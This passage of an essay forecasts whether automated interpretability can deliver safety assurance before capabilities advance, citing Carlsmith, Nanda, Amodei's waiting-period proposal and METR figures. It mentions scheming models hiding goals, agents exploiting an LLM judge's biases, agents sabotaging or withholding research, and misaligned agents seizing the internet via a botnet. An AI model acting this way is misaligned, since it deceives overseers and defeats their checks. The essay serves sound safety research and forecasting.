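Agents would need less human judgment if interpretability had a score they could optimize. One detailed proposal would score a method by how much it helps another agent predict a model's behavior. It works as follows:

1. A research agent develops a method for analyzing networks, using a set of practice tasks.
2. The method analyzes the target model once, without any information about the questions that will follow. Training an SAE would be one example.
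3. A second agent works on new tasks, once with the analysis and once without it.
4. The method earns points for improving the answers and for reducing the compute needed to reach them. The research agent uses the score to improve its methods, but never sees the tasks used for scoring.

The best tasks take a lot of compute to solve by testing the model's behavior, but have answers that software can check. One such task is to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt. Researchers could find the answer with a single brute-force search, then use it to score any number of methods. The proposal's author expects about 25 such tasks to be enough.

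The author thinks developing new approaches to interpretability would take agents with time horizons of 40 to 1,000 hours. Assuming horizons double every 100 to 250 days, the author predicts with 66% confidence that agents will automate this work between 2027 and 2030. The dates are earlier with METR's newer figures. If horizons start at 27 hours in November 2026 and double every 3.6 months, they reach 40 hours in January 2027 and 1,000 hours around June 2028. These dates are probably too early for open-ended research, because the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and models fail half the tasks of that length.

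The success of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers suggests that agents could optimize such a score. But today's interpretability tools would probably score badly, because none of the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested improved an agent's predictions.

The author estimates a 15% chance that methods using only a network's inputs and outputs would beat interpretability on every task, and a 5% chance of completely translating the network into understandable parts. The most likely outcome, at 35%, is that the resulting methods explain a significant part of the network's performance.

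The proposal also has a limit that matters for safety. If the practice tasks use short inputs, the method may never learn to represent a goal that a scheming model pursues over a much longer period. Researchers can't easily add a task that rewards finding such goals, because a person or a model would have to recognize them. If a language model is the judge, the research agent may learn to exploit its biases. The author therefore expects this kind of automation to help with safety problems that have clear objectives, but not with questions such as how to define power-seeking.

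### Why capabilities research may stay ahead

Capabilities researchers often have a usable score already. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric, such as a coding benchmark score, improved. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle most questions, so people mainly have to think about them.

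A lot of capabilities research aims to raise a measurable score, which makes it easier to automate. Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, because people have evaluated normal science well in other fields. Most interpretability experiments are normal science, but the conclusion that a model has no hidden goals is closer to conceptual research.

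Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest of the research. AI systems could help people judge individual results. Researchers could also study how agents behave on tasks people can check, to learn how far to trust them on tasks people can't. Interpretability would help by showing whether an agent works the same way on both kinds of task.

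This plan could fail in several ways. AI assistance might not make up for a lack of expertise. Carlsmith doubts, for instance, that it would enable ordinary crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. A scheming agent could sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Companies might also give the work too little time, compute, or staff.

Carlsmith takes some comfort in evaluation being difficult in many fields, including parts of capabilities research, because this gives companies commercial reasons to solve the problem. But "number-go-up" research, which tries to improve a clear metric, doesn't have to wait for a solution. If capabilities research speeds up first, much of the time available for alignment may be gone before better evaluation methods arrive.

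Meanwhile, interpretability researchers may have more to do. Newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 depend less on written reasoning, so researchers have to learn more from the models' activations. This makes W in the inequality above grow while they work. If W grows as fast as they make progress, they get no closer to timely assurance, even if they work several times faster than before.

### How much assurance interpretability can provide

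Neel Nanda doubts that human researchers could make interpretability reliable enough to guarantee the safety of superintelligence. Nanda once thought this goal was realistic because of a common argument that a deceptive model can easily produce the answers people want, but faking its internal computation would be much harder.

Nanda now thinks this argument accounts for the flaws of behavioral tests but not for equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools are imprecise, and researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it. More generally, Nanda thinks people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system. Nanda suggests roughly defining high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

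Nanda is much less certain about what a huge number of automated researchers could achieve. They might do the equivalent of thousands of years of expert work, and Nanda thinks it reasonably likely that they will exist before superintelligence. They could discover a fundamentally better approach, or examine every feature of a model in detail. Even so, Nanda would probably have them work on overseeing and controlling AI systems before interpretability.

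The required standard therefore matters as much as the speed-up. If interpretability has to provide 99.9% reliability by itself, W may be unachievable without a breakthrough, and a tenfold speed-up with current methods would not help. A less reliable tool can still be valuable as one of several safeguards, which is the role Nanda recommends. Suppose behavioral tests miss 10% of dangerous models and interpretability misses half. If their errors are independent, 5% of dangerous models pass both. The benefit is smaller if the same models tend to evade both.

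### What a waiting period would change

Companies could also gain time by slowing capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for this so that risk prevention can catch up. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to advance alignment.

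In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a complete pause but proposes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much this would delay the full automation of AI research and the later automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much it would delay superintelligence.

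| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The later milestones move by more than the waiting period, probably because slower research delays each new model, which delays the research that model would have done. But Gould and Bostock explain that the effect stays fairly small because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't make the estimates more certain. Lifland also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

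In the example at the start of this section, assurance came three months too late. A two-month delay would not close that gap, but a four-month delay would. Delays also become more valuable as interpretability speeds up, because researchers who work twice as fast can do in four months what used to take eight.

The estimated delays are still far short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If critical capabilities are six model generations away, as Häggström assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days.

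The rule would apply only to capabilities research, so interpretability researchers could use a new model immediately. This would give them a head start, though a small one if the previous model is nearly as good. They would also have two to three months to study each model before capabilities researchers could use it to build its successor. A team that needs four and a half months to understand a model, as in the earlier example, would still not finish in time. But Amodei's proposal would let a government agency extend the wait, and the agency could take the team's progress into account.

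Lifland sees more promise in limiting the compute that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would probably slow capabilities research more than interpretability, because many interpretability experiments need little compute. Interpretability would keep this advantage only if the limit left enough compute for the agents that run those experiments.

### What forecasters should track

Forecasters need separate indicators for each task in an interpretability project, because rapid progress on one task can hide a lack of progress on another. The table lists a possible indicator for each task, some of which would require new tests.

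| Task | What to measure | What an improvement would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Reviewers' ratings of findings from agents' and people's questions, without knowing who chose which | Agents can supply judgment as well as routine labor, so large speed-ups become more plausible |
| Proposing hypotheses | Share of components that agents explain correctly in unpublished circuits from ordinary models | Success no longer depends on small circuits or memorized answers |
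| Designing stimuli | Share of agents' tests that experts consider useful | People can spend less time preparing each experiment |
| Running experiments | Share of false claims that agents correctly fail to reproduce | Laboratories can rely more on agents' positive results |
| Reading results | How much an explanation improves predictions compared with the transcript alone | Internal tools provide information that developers didn't already have |
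| Checking findings | Share of deliberately hidden errors that reviewers miss, and review hours per accepted finding | More of the agents' output can count toward assurance |

These results matter more together than individually. If experiments require fewer resources but reviewers miss as many hidden errors as before, forecasters should expect more papers but little extra assurance. If reviewers miss a smaller share of errors and spend less time on each finding, a large increase in agent labor becomes much more valuable. Counts of papers, labeled features or hours of agent work are poor measures of reviewers' error rate or review time.

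To measure whether it understands models in time, a laboratory could ask the same few questions about each new one, such as whether it recognizes when it is being tested and whether this changes its behavior. The laboratory would record how long its team takes to reach answers that survive causal validation, and compare this with the time until the next model. If the team takes four months and a new model arrives every three, the team is falling behind, even if it works faster than it used to.

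The best available measure of whether interpretability can provide assurance in time is how often auditors miss models that other researchers have trained to hide a dangerous goal. Forecasters should give more weight to tests where the auditors can't search the training data and the model doesn't readily confess. They can then extrapolate the trend to estimate when the miss rate will meet whatever standard they consider necessary, and compare that date with forecasts of when the dangerous capability will arrive. The estimated date is probably too early, because auditors who rarely miss planted goals may still miss goals that arise naturally.

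The most useful indicators of capabilities progress are METR's time horizons, its estimates of acceleration and the share of research that AI leads. Forecasters should also track the length of tasks that models can complete without written reasoning. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* summarizes a LessWrong article that discusses time horizons of this kind. If these horizons rise quickly, developers will depend more on interpretability, and forecasters should raise their estimate of the work that remains.

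Official announcements may come too late to give good warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would have roughly doubled by then.
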